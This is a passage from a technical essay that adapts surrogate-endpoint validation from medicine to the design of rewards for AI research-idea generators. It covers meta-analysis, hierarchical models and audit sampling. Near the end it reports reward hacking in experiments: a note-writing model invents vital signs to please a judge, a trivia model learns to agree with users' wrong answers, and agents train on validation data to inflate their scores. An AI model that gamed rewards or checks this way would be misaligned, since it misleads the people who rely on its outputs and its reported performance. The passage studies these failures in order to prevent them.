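where $T$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the final outcome. If hematocrit met this condition, patients with the same hematocrit would face the same risk of death whichever dose they took. A dose that raised hematocrit would then have reduced deaths, but deaths rose.

The criterion is clear but hard to use. To confirm it, a researcher has to show that the treatment makes no difference to the outcome among patients with the same surrogate value. A small trial will usually find no difference whether or not one exists, so a poor surrogate can appear valid. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to statistical software, gives this lack of power as a main reason why single trials rarely settle whether a surrogate is valid. A very large trial, however, can detect a tiny leftover effect and lead researchers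 to reject a surrogate that is good enough for most purposes. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

Comparing patients with the same surrogate value can also be unfair. Suppose frail patients tend to have a low hematocrit and to die sooner. A patient with a hematocrit of 40 on the high dose may be a frail person whom the drug brought up to that level, while one with 40 on the standard dose was probably healthier to begin with. The first patient is more likely to die even if the drug does no harm. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that randomising the treatment doesn't solve this, because the surrogate and the outcome can still share a cause. The checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial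 reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* concludes that Prentice's criteria are conceptually important but of limited practical use.

Validation aims to rule out the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the outcome. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) gives the arrhythmia drugs as the most famous case. Those drugs probably had a harmful effect separate from their effect on the surrogate, but the paradox can occur without one.

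Suppose a new way of training AI models speeds up early learning by one point on 70% of tasks and slows it by one point on the other 30%. Faster early learning improves the final result on every task, but only by 0.1 per point on the first group and by 1 per point on the second. Then:

- the method speeds up early learning on average, by $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points;
- faster early learning helps on average, by $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.37$ per point;
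- the method still makes the final result worse on average, by $0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.23$.

So it isn't enough to know that the proxy causes the outcome and that the idea improves the proxy. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the more general point that a surrogate's average causal effect on the outcome must exceed some positive threshold to rule out the surrogate paradox.

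### Comparing effects across trials

A more practical approach is to check across many treatments whether those that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. A task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, recommended this in 2026 in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues). The guidance distinguishes three kinds of evidence, and each has a counterpart for research ideas.

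| Evidence | Question about LDL cholesterol | Question about early learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | Is there a biological reason why lowering LDL would save lives? | Is there a reason why faster early learning would lead to a better final model? |
| Individual-level association | Do patients with lower LDL live longer? | Among training runs of one method, do the runs that learn faster early on end up better? |
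| Effect-level association (doctors say "trial-level") | Do treatments that lower LDL more save more lives? | Do methods that speed up early learning more also improve the final model more? |

Training with a reward means deliberately changing the proxy, and only an effect-level association concerns what happens after such a change. Bujkiewicz and colleagues warn that survival forecasts based on individual-level evidence are particularly vulnerable to the surrogate paradox.

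To estimate an effect-level association, a statistician does a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials:

1. Collect randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome.
2. For each trial, calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, both relative to the control group. Each trial becomes one point on a graph.
3. Fit a line through the points.
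4. Leave out each trial in turn, predict its effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate, and check the prediction against the real result.

In a model that Daniels and Hughes proposed in 1997, the line is

$$y_i = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 s_i + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, \psi^2),$$

where $s_i$ is the true effect of treatment $i$ on the surrogate, $y_i$ is its true effect on the outcome, and $\psi$ measures how far the treatments scatter around the line. For a perfect surrogate, $\lambda_0$ is zero, so that no effect on the surrogate means no effect on the outcome. The slope $\lambda_1$ is not zero, and $\psi$ is zero, so that the surrogate predicts the outcome exactly.

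Ordinary regression is unsuitable for step 3 because each trial only estimates the two effects, and noise in the estimated surrogate effects makes the slope look flatter than it is. The two estimates also come from the same patients, so their errors are correlated. If the treated group happens to contain healthier people, the drug will look better on both measures, which creates an association by chance. Bujkiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend bivariate models, which account for the errors in both estimates and the correlation between those errors.

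People usually summarise the result with $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. *Comparing Bayesian hierarchical meta-regression methods and evaluating the influence of priors* (Collier, Haaland and colleagues, 2024) cites a scale on which a surrogate is weak below about 0.5, moderate up to about 0.72 and strong above that. Agencies disagree about whether to set a cut-off. Only Germany's sets a minimum correlation, while guidance for England's agency, NICE, suggests focusing on the predictions and their uncertainty.

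NICE's approach seems better for choosing a reward, because $R^2$ depends on which treatments people happened to test. For a line with $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\psi = 0.1$, $R^2$ is 0.86 if the effects on the surrogate have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.50 if their standard deviation is 0.2. The surrogate predicts each outcome equally well in both cases.

The surrogate threshold effect avoids this problem. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts an effect on the outcome above zero, allowing for the scatter. If we use the same line and treat its parameters as known, 95% of outcomes lie within $1.96 \times 0.1 = 0.196$ of the prediction, so a treatment must improve the surrogate by at least $0.196 / 0.5 = 0.39$. Bujkiewicz and colleagues use a stricter version that requires a clinically meaningful effect on the outcome. If the smallest improvement that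 matters to patients is 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.59.

Hsiao and Parast instead estimate the probability that a new treatment does harm. They use completed studies to learn how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome varies between studies. They then simulate, say, 500 versions of that relationship for the new study and count how often the treatment's effect on the outcome is negative. For a research generator, this would estimate the chance that a high-scoring idea does worse than the baseline.

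### The same surrogate in different drug classes

The line describes the kinds of treatment used to fit it. Bujkiewicz and colleagues illustrate effect-level evidence with statin trials, in which differences in LDL cholesterol predicted the survival benefit. Some newer drug classes also brought benefits. *Novel Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol Reduction Therapies for the Secondary Prevention*, which pooled six trials with 52,802 patients, found that PCSK9 antibodies reduced major cardiovascular events by 15%. The estimate for bempedoic acid was 25%, though the true figure could plausibly be between 1% and 43%. But torcetrapib, which also lowered LDL, increased cardiovascular illness and deaths, according to *Effect of HDL-Raising Drugs on Cardiovascular Outcomes*.

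Even if a drug has no harmful side effect, a line fitted to statin trials could mispredict its benefit. Besides lowering LDL, statins reduce inflammation and stabilise the plaques in arteries, and the line includes the benefit of those effects. It will therefore probably overestimate the benefit of a drug that lowers LDL by the same amount and does nothing else.

Cancer researchers have compared drug classes more directly. In advanced colorectal cancer, the usual surrogate for overall survival is progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. An early analysis of chemotherapy alone found a strong effect-level association, but a later analysis of all modern treatments found a weaker one. In *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (2020), Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each of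 three drug classes.

| Drug class | Trials | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 15 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) |
| Anti-angiogenic drugs, which cut off a tumour's blood supply | 11 | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.80) |
| Anti-EGFR drugs, which block a growth signal | 9 | 0.13 (−0.54 to 1.03) |

Anti-angiogenic drugs have a steeper slope than chemotherapy, but their results scatter more. Based on the central estimates, a chemotherapy would have to cut the rate of progression or death by about 17% before one could expect any gain in survival, and an anti-angiogenic drug by about 35%. The real thresholds are higher, because these figures ignore the uncertainty in the fitted lines. For anti-EGFR drugs, the interval includes everything from a negative slope, where improvement on the surrogate predicts worse survival, to a one-for-one benefit, so the nine trials left it unclear whether the surrogate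 worked.

Later evidence makes the differences between drug classes look smaller. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Poad, Khan and colleagues, 2022) collected 66 trials and found that progression-free survival was a good surrogate overall, with no distinct differences between classes. Its apparent failure for anti-EGFR drugs was therefore probably due to a shortage of data. Still, in most classes, outcomes lay closer to a line fitted to that class alone than to one fitted to all the trials. Class mattered more when tumour shrinkage was the surrogate for progression-free survival. The variance around the line was then 0.19 across all trials but 0.03 for anti-EGFR drugs combined with chemotherapy. How much class matters seems to depend on the surrogate, and a designer can't know this without checking.

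Few surrogates have passed such a check. Only one of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival, according to *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Bujkiewicz and colleagues note that the FDA has nonetheless based about 60% of its new drug approvals over the last two decades on surrogates. The FDA also publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, without saying how strong the evidence for each one is. Drug developers treat a place in the table as an endorsement. Reward designers could easily do something similar and adopt a judge because a well-known laboratory used it.

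### Borrowing strength between classes

Fitting a separate line for each class quickly uses up the data, and fitting one line for everything hides the differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise. Each class $j$ has its own slope, but the model treats the slopes as draws from a common distribution:

$$\lambda_{1j} \sim N(\beta, \xi^2),$$

where $\beta$ is the average slope across classes and $\xi$ is how much the classes differ. The estimate for a class is then a weighted average of the slope in its own data and $\beta$. If the class's own estimate has a standard error of $\sigma$, its own data get a weight of

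$$w = \frac{\xi^2}{\xi^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose other classes suggest $\beta = 0.5$ and $\xi = 0.2$, and a new class has a slope of −0.5 in its own data. If the new class has only a few trials and its slope has a standard error of 0.6, the weight on its own data is 0.1 and the combined estimate is 0.4. The combined estimate falls to 0 with a standard error of 0.2, and to −0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. It therefore takes a lot of evidence to move the estimate far from the other classes, which helps if the unusual slope is noise but does harm if it is real.

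Papanikos and colleagues tested this on simulated data from 35 trials across five classes, one of which had a strong association but only four trials. Analysed alone, that class met their criteria for a strong surrogate in just 6% of simulations, compared with 80–82% when the model also used information from the other classes. The model labelled classes with a weak association as strong in only 3–7% of simulations. When every class had 16 trials, using information from the other classes made almost no difference.

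But the slope was positive in every simulated class, so the simulations don't show whether borrowing would hide a class in which the proxy points the wrong way, the worst case for a reward. Papanikos and colleagues also built a version that stops borrowing for a class whose slope looks too different, and this did better when one class was unusual. But on the real data for tumour shrinkage, both versions raised the typical prediction error for anti-angiogenic drugs from 0.145 to 0.206, probably because they pulled that class too far towards the others.

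Collier and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in simulations with three classes of 15 trials each. In one set-up, the surrogate was weak in one class and strong in the other two. When they fitted a single line to all the trials, the 95% prediction intervals for the weak class contained the true effect only 79% of the time. Fitting a separate line to each class raised this to 95%. A hierarchical model reached 89%, but the separate lines' intervals were about 2.5 times as wide. The hierarchical model also overestimated the weak surrogate's $R^2$, giving 0.64 on average when the true value was 0.35. Fifteen trials are too few to rely on a single $R^2$ estimate.

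### Treating each executed idea as a trial

For a research generator, each idea that someone carries out corresponds to a trial, and an existing method serves as the control group. The designer scores the idea and the existing method with the proxy, then carries out both under the same conditions and measures the final outcome. The difference in proxy score and the difference in outcome give one point on the graph. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds or datasets shows how uncertain that point is.

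Without a baseline, easy problems can create a false association between the proxy and the outcome, since ideas for them may get high scores and good results whatever their quality. The choice of baseline also matters. Bujkiewicz and colleagues note that an association may hold in trials against placebo but not in trials against another active drug. A badly tuned baseline is the equivalent of a placebo, because almost any idea can beat it on both the proxy and the outcome. Designers should compare ideas with the best existing method, which a useful idea has to beat.

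The next step is to fit a line for each class. The small example below, which uses gains over a baseline, shows what can go wrong if the designer skips this.

| | Proxy gains | Outcome gains |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Class B | 6, 7, 8 | 7, 6, 5 |

Across all six ideas, the mean proxy gain is 5 and the mean outcome gain is 4. The products of the deviations from these means sum to 20, and the squared deviations sum to 28 for each variable, so the correlation is $20/28 = 0.71$. Within each class, the correlation is −1. The pooled correlation is positive only because class B has higher average gains than class A on both measures, a pattern called Simpson's paradox.

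Suppose a generator is at first equally likely to propose any of the six ideas, so its average outcome is 4. Training first moves it towards class B, where the average outcome is 6, so a designer who tracks outcomes sees real progress. Further training then favours the highest-scoring idea in class B, and the outcome falls to 5. If the pattern continues beyond these six ideas, an idea that scores 10 will have an outcome of 3, which is below the starting average. If only class A ideas apply to a problem, the reward favours the worst idea from the start of training.

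The designer could not have detected this problem from $R^2$. The pooled value is 0.51, moderate on the scale above, and the value within each class is a perfect 1, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. The designer has to look at the slope. If the slopes were really −1, the designer could even use the proxy in reverse, predicting an outcome of 5 minus the score in class A and 13 minus the score in class B, but three ideas are too few to give a slope anyone should trust.

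This problem may have appeared in the projects that Si and colleagues ran, where early excitement scores correlated negatively with later ones for AI ideas and positively for human ideas. With so few ideas, the difference could easily be chance.

### From small experiments to large ones

A small experiment is a more direct proxy than a judge's opinion, but its usefulness also depends on the class of hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory has tested many ideas for training AI models at both small and full scale. On average, each 1% gain in the small runs led to a 0.3% gain at full scale for new optimisers (algorithms for updating a model's weights) and a 0.9% gain for ways of filtering the training data. In both classes, the full-scale results vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

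Suppose a generator proposes an optimiser that gains 10% in a small run and a data filter that gains 6%. A reward equal to the small-run gain would favour the optimiser, but the lines predict full-scale gains of 3% for the optimiser and 5.4% for the filter. The surrogate threshold effect is about 13% for optimisers and 4.4% for filters, so only the filter's small-run gain is large enough to predict a full-scale gain with confidence.

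These numbers are made up, but there are good reasons to expect gains to shrink by different amounts. A new optimiser may do well in a small run because nobody tuned the standard optimiser properly, or because it fixes a problem that large models don't have. A filter that removes bad text may help at any model size.

Among studies of AI systems, *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* comes close to this kind of validation, with a judge's score as the proxy. AI agents wrote tests for 158 known bugs in seven Python projects, and model judges scored how well the agents had worked. Neither the agents nor the judges saw the final outcome, which was whether a test failed on the faulty code, passed once a developer had fixed the bug, and kept failing after an unrelated change. Only 208 of 1,255 attempts passed all three checks. A developer who checked only that a test ran and failed on the faulty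 code would have accepted 722.

The analysis fitted its predictions on six projects and tested them on the seventh, repeating this for each project, so it measured whether the judges' scores predicted success on a new project. When one attempt succeeded and another failed, the largest judge's score identified the successful one 73% of the time. A developer already knew the result of the visible check and the cost of the attempt. Adding the score to that information improved accuracy on such pairs by 5 percentage points. Four smaller judges gave no clear improvement. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read, captured most of what the largest judge added.

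That test is careful, but its evidence is still individual-level. Attempts with higher scores succeeded more often, among agents that nobody had trained to score well. To show an effect-level association, researchers would have to change the agents in many ways and check whether the changes that raised the judge's score also raised the success rate.

### Unclear, small and new classes

Research ideas are harder to sort into classes than drugs, because an idea often combines several mechanisms. Even among the drug trials that Poad and colleagues collected, fifteen fit into no class. Collier and colleagues' methods assume that the classes are fixed in advance and that every trial is in the right one. An analyst who defines the classes after seeing the results can make almost any proxy look good. It's safer to assign each idea to a class by its proposed mechanism before carrying it out, and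 to keep the classes only if they improve predictions for ideas left out of the analysis.

Unlike a drug, a generator can also exploit the classes. In the example above, the same proxy score predicts an outcome 8 points higher in class B than in class A. A generator trained on those predictions would learn to describe its ideas in the language of class B. The class label therefore shouldn't depend on the generator's own description. A label based on a separate check of the code or the experimental plan would be harder to game.

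Scarce data are a more serious obstacle. Testing 16 ideas in each of five classes would cost $216,000 at the roughly $2,700 per idea that Si and colleagues paid. Borrowing strength across classes can cut this a lot. When Papanikos and colleagues simulated five similar classes, borrowing identified strong associations 89% of the time with 35 trials, compared with 81% for 80 trials without borrowing. Thirty-five ideas would cost about $95,000, but one attempt at a research idea is probably a much noisier measurement than one of these simulated trials, so more ideas would be needed. Choosing which ideas to carry out is also a problem, because fitting a line requires a range of scores and the designer therefore has to include some low-scoring ideas.

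Several health agencies advise against applying a surrogate to a new type of treatment, and the same concern applies to a completely new kind of idea. Collier and colleagues suggest drawing the new class's slope from the common distribution, which makes the prediction more uncertain. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\xi = 0.2$, the slope would lie between about 0.1 and 0.9. With $\xi = 0.5$, it would lie between about −0.5 and 1.5, so an improvement in the proxy might predict a worse outcome. A handful of classes provides very little information about $\xi$, so the predicted range depends heavily on the designer's prior assumptions. The common distribution also describes the classes people have already tried, and a really new mechanism may not resemble any of them.

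Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, take the more cautious approach of choosing the version of a surrogate that does best in the worst case the data allow. If the data can't rule out that the surrogate and the outcome move in opposite directions, their method shrinks the surrogate's weight towards zero.

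That caution would lead a research generator to avoid new kinds of ideas, which are often the ones people most want from it. Training usually compares each idea with the average of its group, so an idea with a reward of zero loses to any idea with a positive one. The designer could leave new kinds of ideas out of the comparison until someone has carried out a few of them. Carrying out four would cost about $11,000 at Si and colleagues' rates. Papanikos and colleagues' simulations suggest that four can be enough to recognise a good proxy if the new class resembles the old ones, but the designer will need more if it doesn't.

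## How should final outcomes be held out for audit?

Validating a proxy requires final outcomes, so a designer has to decide which ideas to carry out. If the designer picks only the highest-scoring ideas because they seem most likely to be worth the money, the audit won't show which good ideas the proxy rejected.

A proxy can look good on the ideas it selects while rejecting many others that would have worked. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 ideas, the proxy selects 100, and 60 of those work. Of the 900 rejected ideas, 9 might have worked, or 90 might have. If 90 would have worked, the proxy rejected more good ideas than it selected, but the results from the 100 selected ideas would be the same in either case.

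*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be biased when doctors give only selected patients the definitive test for the disease. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Insurers have the same problem because they usually investigate the most suspicious claims. As a result, they can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025).

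In a training loop, wrongly rejected ideas stay rejected because nobody observes their outcomes. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes fixing this by auditing some rejected candidates at a known rate that doesn't depend on their scores.

Drug discovery has a good example of checking a proxy along its whole range. *G protein-coupled receptors*, a review, describes a study in which a program scored how well 138 million molecules would fit a dopamine receptor. The share of tested molecules that bound fell almost steadily as the scores got worse. The researchers could see this only because they tested molecules with a range of scores.

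Designers need different samples for the two purposes of an audit. To estimate how well the proxy currently predicts final outcomes, they need a random sample in which each idea's probability of selection is known. To find the proxy's worst errors, they need ideas like those the generator would propose after being trained on the proxy.

### Estimating how well the proxy does

A random audit doesn't have to treat all ideas equally. The designer can audit high scorers more often, as long as every idea has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose 90 of the 900 rejected ideas would work, and the designer audits each high scorer with a probability of 50% and each rejected idea with a probability of 5%. On average, this gives:

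- 50 audits of high scorers, with 30 successes;
- 45 audits of rejected ideas, with 4.5 successes.

The raw success rate among audited ideas is 34.5 out of 95, or 36%, but the true rate across all 1,000 ideas is 15%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when the choice of audits depends on the score, a simple average can stay wrong even with unlimited audits. Dividing each success by its audit probability corrects the error. The 30 successes audited with probability 0.5 then count as 60, and the 4.5 audited with probability 0.05 count as 90, which gives the correct total of 150.

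This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because each success among the rejected ideas counts as twenty. Its standard error is about 42 successes, or 4 percentage points.

The proxy can help reduce the noise, since it provides a prediction for every idea, audited or not. Let $f_i$ be the predicted outcome of idea $i$, $y_i$ its final outcome and $p_i$ its audit probability, and let $D_i$ be 1 if the designer audits it and 0 otherwise. The corrected estimate is

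$$\hat{y}_i = f_i + \frac{D_i}{p_i}\,(y_i - f_i).$$

The audit happens with probability $p_i$, so $D_i/p_i$ is 1 on average. Over many random draws, $\hat{y}_i$ therefore averages $f_i + (y_i - f_i) = y_i$.

For example, suppose the proxy predicts 0.8 for an idea whose true outcome is 0.3, and the audit probability is 10%. Nine times out of ten, there is no audit and the estimate stays at 0.8. One time in ten, the audit finds an error of −0.5, which the formula multiplies by ten, making the estimate $0.8 - 5 = -4.2$. The average is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times (-4.2) = 0.3$, the true outcome. An estimate of −4.2 is far off for a single idea, but these errors cancel when the designer averages over many ideas.

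Bad predictions make that average less precise, but even arbitrarily bad ones don't bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that were too generous, judges that shared most of their errors, and judges that all gave reversed verdicts on the same 8% of cases. The method's conclusions stayed valid in all three tests.

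A bad enough judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than one based only on human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that a weakly correlated judge could increase the standard deviation by a factor of up to 1.8. If predictions and outcomes have the same spread and a correlation of $c$, the variance of the prediction errors is $2(1-c)$ times the variance of the outcomes. With many unaudited ideas, the correction therefore improves precision only if $c$ is above 0.5.

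Designers can avoid this loss by relying on the prediction only to the extent that it is informative about the outcome. In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) trace the corrected estimate to 1990s work on surrogate outcomes and add a step that first learns from the labelled cases how the outcome depends on the prediction. They show that, with enough data, the new estimate is always at least as precise as one that uses the labelled cases alone.

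But the correction may add little. With the best weight on the prediction, the variance falls to about $1 - c^2$ of what the audits alone would give, where $c$ is the correlation between the proxy and final outcomes. The best correlation that Bao and colleagues found between a model judge and scientists' ratings was 0.35. If a proxy correlated that well with final outcomes, 100 audited ideas would give about as precise an estimate as 114 without the correction. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* also found very little gain from choosing the weight well. So for today's judges, the main benefit comes from choosing the audits at random.

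### The Audited Surrogate Bandit

So far, the designer has fixed the audit probabilities in advance. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) introduces the Audited Surrogate Bandit, a method that adjusts them as results come in. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees the result only for the option it chose. Here, the learner sees a surrogate after each choice and then decides whether to audit the final outcome, which it can do at most $B$ times in $T$ rounds.

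For a research generator, a round could begin with a research goal, and the options could be $K$ ways of approaching it. The learner also has $N$ policies, which are rules for choosing an option given the goal. In each round it does the following:

1. It chooses an option at random, favouring options recommended by policies that have done well so far.
2. It sets a preliminary audit probability according to how much the final outcome would help it compare policies. If all the leading policies recommend the same option, the outcome can't separate them.
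3. It looks at the surrogate. If surrogates like this one have left a lot of uncertainty about the outcome in the past, it raises the audit probability, and otherwise it lowers it.
4. It decides at random whether to audit, computes the corrected estimate, and updates its view of each policy.

The method spends exactly $B$ audits. Lee and Kosorok measure its performance by regret, the total loss in final outcomes from not always choosing the best option. Compared with the best of the $N$ policies, its regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of

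$$\sqrt{KT \log N}\,\left(1 + \sqrt{T/B}\right),$$

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. With an audit in every round, the bracket equals 2. It rises to 6 if the learner audits 4% of rounds and to 11 if it audits 1%, so a hundredth of the audits makes the bound only 5.5 times as large. Lee and Kosorok also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is useless, because the corrected estimate remains unbiased.

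They also show why it helps to look at the surrogate before deciding whether to audit. Suppose the final outcome reveals which of two options is better only in some rounds, and the surrogate shows which rounds those are, but not which option is better. A learner that looks first can wait for an informative round and identify the better option with a single audit, so its expected regret is at most half a point, however long it runs. A learner that has to decide before looking wastes audits on uninformative rounds, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to $T/B$.

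In simulations with 8 options, 256 policies, 100,000 rounds and 3,000 audits, the method had lower regret than auditing at random or using all the audits at the start. It also beat versions that dropped either step 2 or step 3. Lee and Kosorok then tested the method on real data from a video app, where the surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds and the outcome was how much of the video they watched. They compared the full method with the version that ignores the surrogate when choosing audits. The full method's advantage was clearest when it could audit 4–8% of rounds. At 2%, the start-up phase, which audits every round, used 77% of the budget.

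A research generator would have far fewer audits. Suppose it proposes 32,000 ideas, about as many as Tong and colleagues' generator did in training, and the designer can carry out only 35. With the simulation's 8 options and 256 policies, the expression above comes to about 37,000. If each outcome lies between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 32,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. The method also assumes that the final outcome arrives before the next round begins, which is unrealistic when an experiment takes three months. Its ideas about which outcomes to audit still seem useful, but nobody has tested the method on research ideas.

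### Finding the proxy's worst errors

A random audit is a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 ideas, a random audit of 500 ideas has a $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, chance of missing it. At the $2,700 per idea that Si and colleagues paid, that audit would cost $1.35 million. The audit would need to cover about 3,000 ideas to have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

Training can make such faults common. In the first section's example, strong optimisation pressure raised the share of flawed ideas from 0.1% to 96% of the output. The audit should therefore cover the kinds of output that the generator is likely to produce after training.

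Dandapanthula and colleagues developed a way to do this called envelope sampling. Suppose the designer audits outputs drawn from a distribution $q$, uses them to correct the judge's reward to $r$, and then trains the generator on $r$. Let $h$ be the true reward. Compared with training on $h$ directly, the loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda} \; C \; \mathrm{Var}_q(h - r),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty from the first section. The variance measures the errors that remain in the corrected reward on the audited outputs. An error that is the same for every output doesn't count, because it doesn't change which ones training prefers.

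$C$ measures how well the audit covers what training might produce. It is the largest ratio between the probability that a trained model gives an output and the probability that the audit draws it, across models trained on $r$, on $h$ or on a mixture of the two. If a trained model could produce some output 1,000 times as often as the audit draws it, an error that looks negligible in the audit could do 1,000 times as much damage as the audit suggests. In a related result, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's scores alone can't determine a new agent's true performance if the labelled examples don't cover what the agent produces.

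The example of the flawed ideas shows what good coverage requires. If we treat flawed and sound ideas as two outputs:

- A random audit draws flawed ideas 0.1% of the time, while a model trained on the uncorrected judge produces them 96% of the time, a ratio of about 960.
- An audit of that trained model's own ideas draws sound ones only 4% of the time. A model trained on the true reward would produce them 99.9% of the time, a ratio of about 23.
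- An audit that draws each kind half the time keeps both ratios at 2 or below.

Envelope sampling generalises the third option. For each possible output, it takes the highest probability that any model trained on a plausible reward would give that output, then scales these probabilities to sum to one. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this distribution has the smallest possible worst-case ratio. A reward counts as plausible if it is close to the current judge, but they admit that designers usually can't verify that the true reward meets this condition.

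The designer trains a trial copy of the generator on the uncorrected judge and samples ideas from it, keeping the rarer ones more often. After experts label the ideas, the designer corrects the judge and restarts training from the original generator.

Envelope sampling helps most when the judge overrates many rare outputs and each audit corrects only the output audited. Suppose ten such outputs together make up 0.1% of the generator's ideas. Finding all ten would take about 29,000 random audits on average. Under Dandapanthula and colleagues' assumptions, and with strong enough training pressure, envelope sampling would need at most about 64. They prove that no way of choosing audits can do much better.

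In the first of two tasks used to test the method, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge gave credit for recording vital signs, even invented ones. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs were completely normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18.

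Another model rewrote the judge's scoring rules using just eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the original model, which rarely invented vital signs, 128 training updates raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% and lowered the quality score from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling instead, the share fell to 1.0% and the quality score was 0.658. So envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training.

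In the second task, which was trivia, the user suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and training on the judge raised this to 37.7%. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of labelling whatever the trial copy produced, without favouring its rarer outputs.

| Result | Labels from the original model | Labels from the trial copy | Envelope sampling |
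|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes with three or more invented vital signs (after 64 updates) | 29 of 192 | 1 of 192 | 4 of 192 |
| Quality of clinical notes (after 64 updates) | 0.589 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Wrong trivia answers after 256 labels | 33.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Draws needed to label all 116 trivia answers | Over 14,000 | 1,055 | 450 |

The simpler approach was about as good on clinical notes and only slightly worse on trivia, so most of the benefit comes from looking at what a trained generator produces. It did badly in a simulation with four faults that the judge overrated to different degrees. The trial copy mostly produced the most overrated fault, so labelling its outputs fixed that fault and left the others. Envelope sampling fixed nearly all of the damage with 64 labels.

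The experiments were limited because a stronger language model labelled the notes instead of doctors, and the trivia task allowed only two answers per question. Eight labels may also have been enough only because each came with a written explanation that another model could turn into a general rule. If eight labels were also enough for research ideas, they would cost about $22,000 in total. But a failed experiment is harder to interpret than an invented blood pressure, since the idea may be bad or the researcher may have made a mistake.

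A targeted sample contains far more faults than ordinary output, so its raw average would make the proxy look much worse than it is. Designers still need the random audit to estimate how well the proxy performs on ordinary output.

### Why an outcome used for training is no longer a check

After a designer corrects a reward using an audited outcome, testing the new reward on that outcome shows very little. In the extreme case, a reward could memorise the results of 50 audited ideas and score them all correctly, but be no better than before on any other idea.

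Choosing between rewards causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a designer writes 20 versions of a judge and tests them on the same 50 audited ideas. Each version has a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors are independent. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average by luck.

The safest solution is to test each reward on new outcomes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows an update only if developers freeze it before collecting a fresh audit sample. But when every outcome costs thousands of dollars, designers will want to reuse the same holdout.

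How quickly a reused holdout becomes unreliable depends on how much information each use reveals. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model spend 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that classifies land cover. They kept a change if it improved the program's score on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. When they simply took the best-scoring change each round, 75 of about 390 accepted changes over 30 runs brought no real improvement.

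Their own method shows the model only the change that was accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It accepted no false improvements. Surprisingly, the two methods produced about equally good final programs, with improvements of 7.02 and 7.04 percentage points. The false improvements mainly distorted the measured progress, which was 0.43 points too high with the simple rule and 0.05 with theirs.

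*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also found that reusing validation data can do little harm. Its AI agents spent up to several hundred rounds improving machine-learning models and saw only a validation score each time. On all eight datasets, that score stayed close to the score on data the agents never accessed. Telling the agents only whether each attempt beat the previous best worked just as well as giving the score. But when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, they began training on that data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

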